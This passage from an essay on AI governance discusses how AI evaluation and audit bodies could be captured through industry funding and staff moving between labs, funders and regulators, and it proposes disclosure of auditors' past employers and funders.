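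The new bodies could also be captured through money. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Accenture makes money by helping organisations use AI, so it gains when they trust the models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but an assessor that hopes for such an offer may be reluctant to annoy a potential buyer.

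Staff move between these organisations too. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, two have joined Coefficient Giving, and one has joined the California office that receives incident reports. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the California office needs people who understand the subject. But any audit board set up soon would recruit from the same small group. It would therefore need to publish its members' past employers and funders, and to include people who study harms that this group seldom works on.
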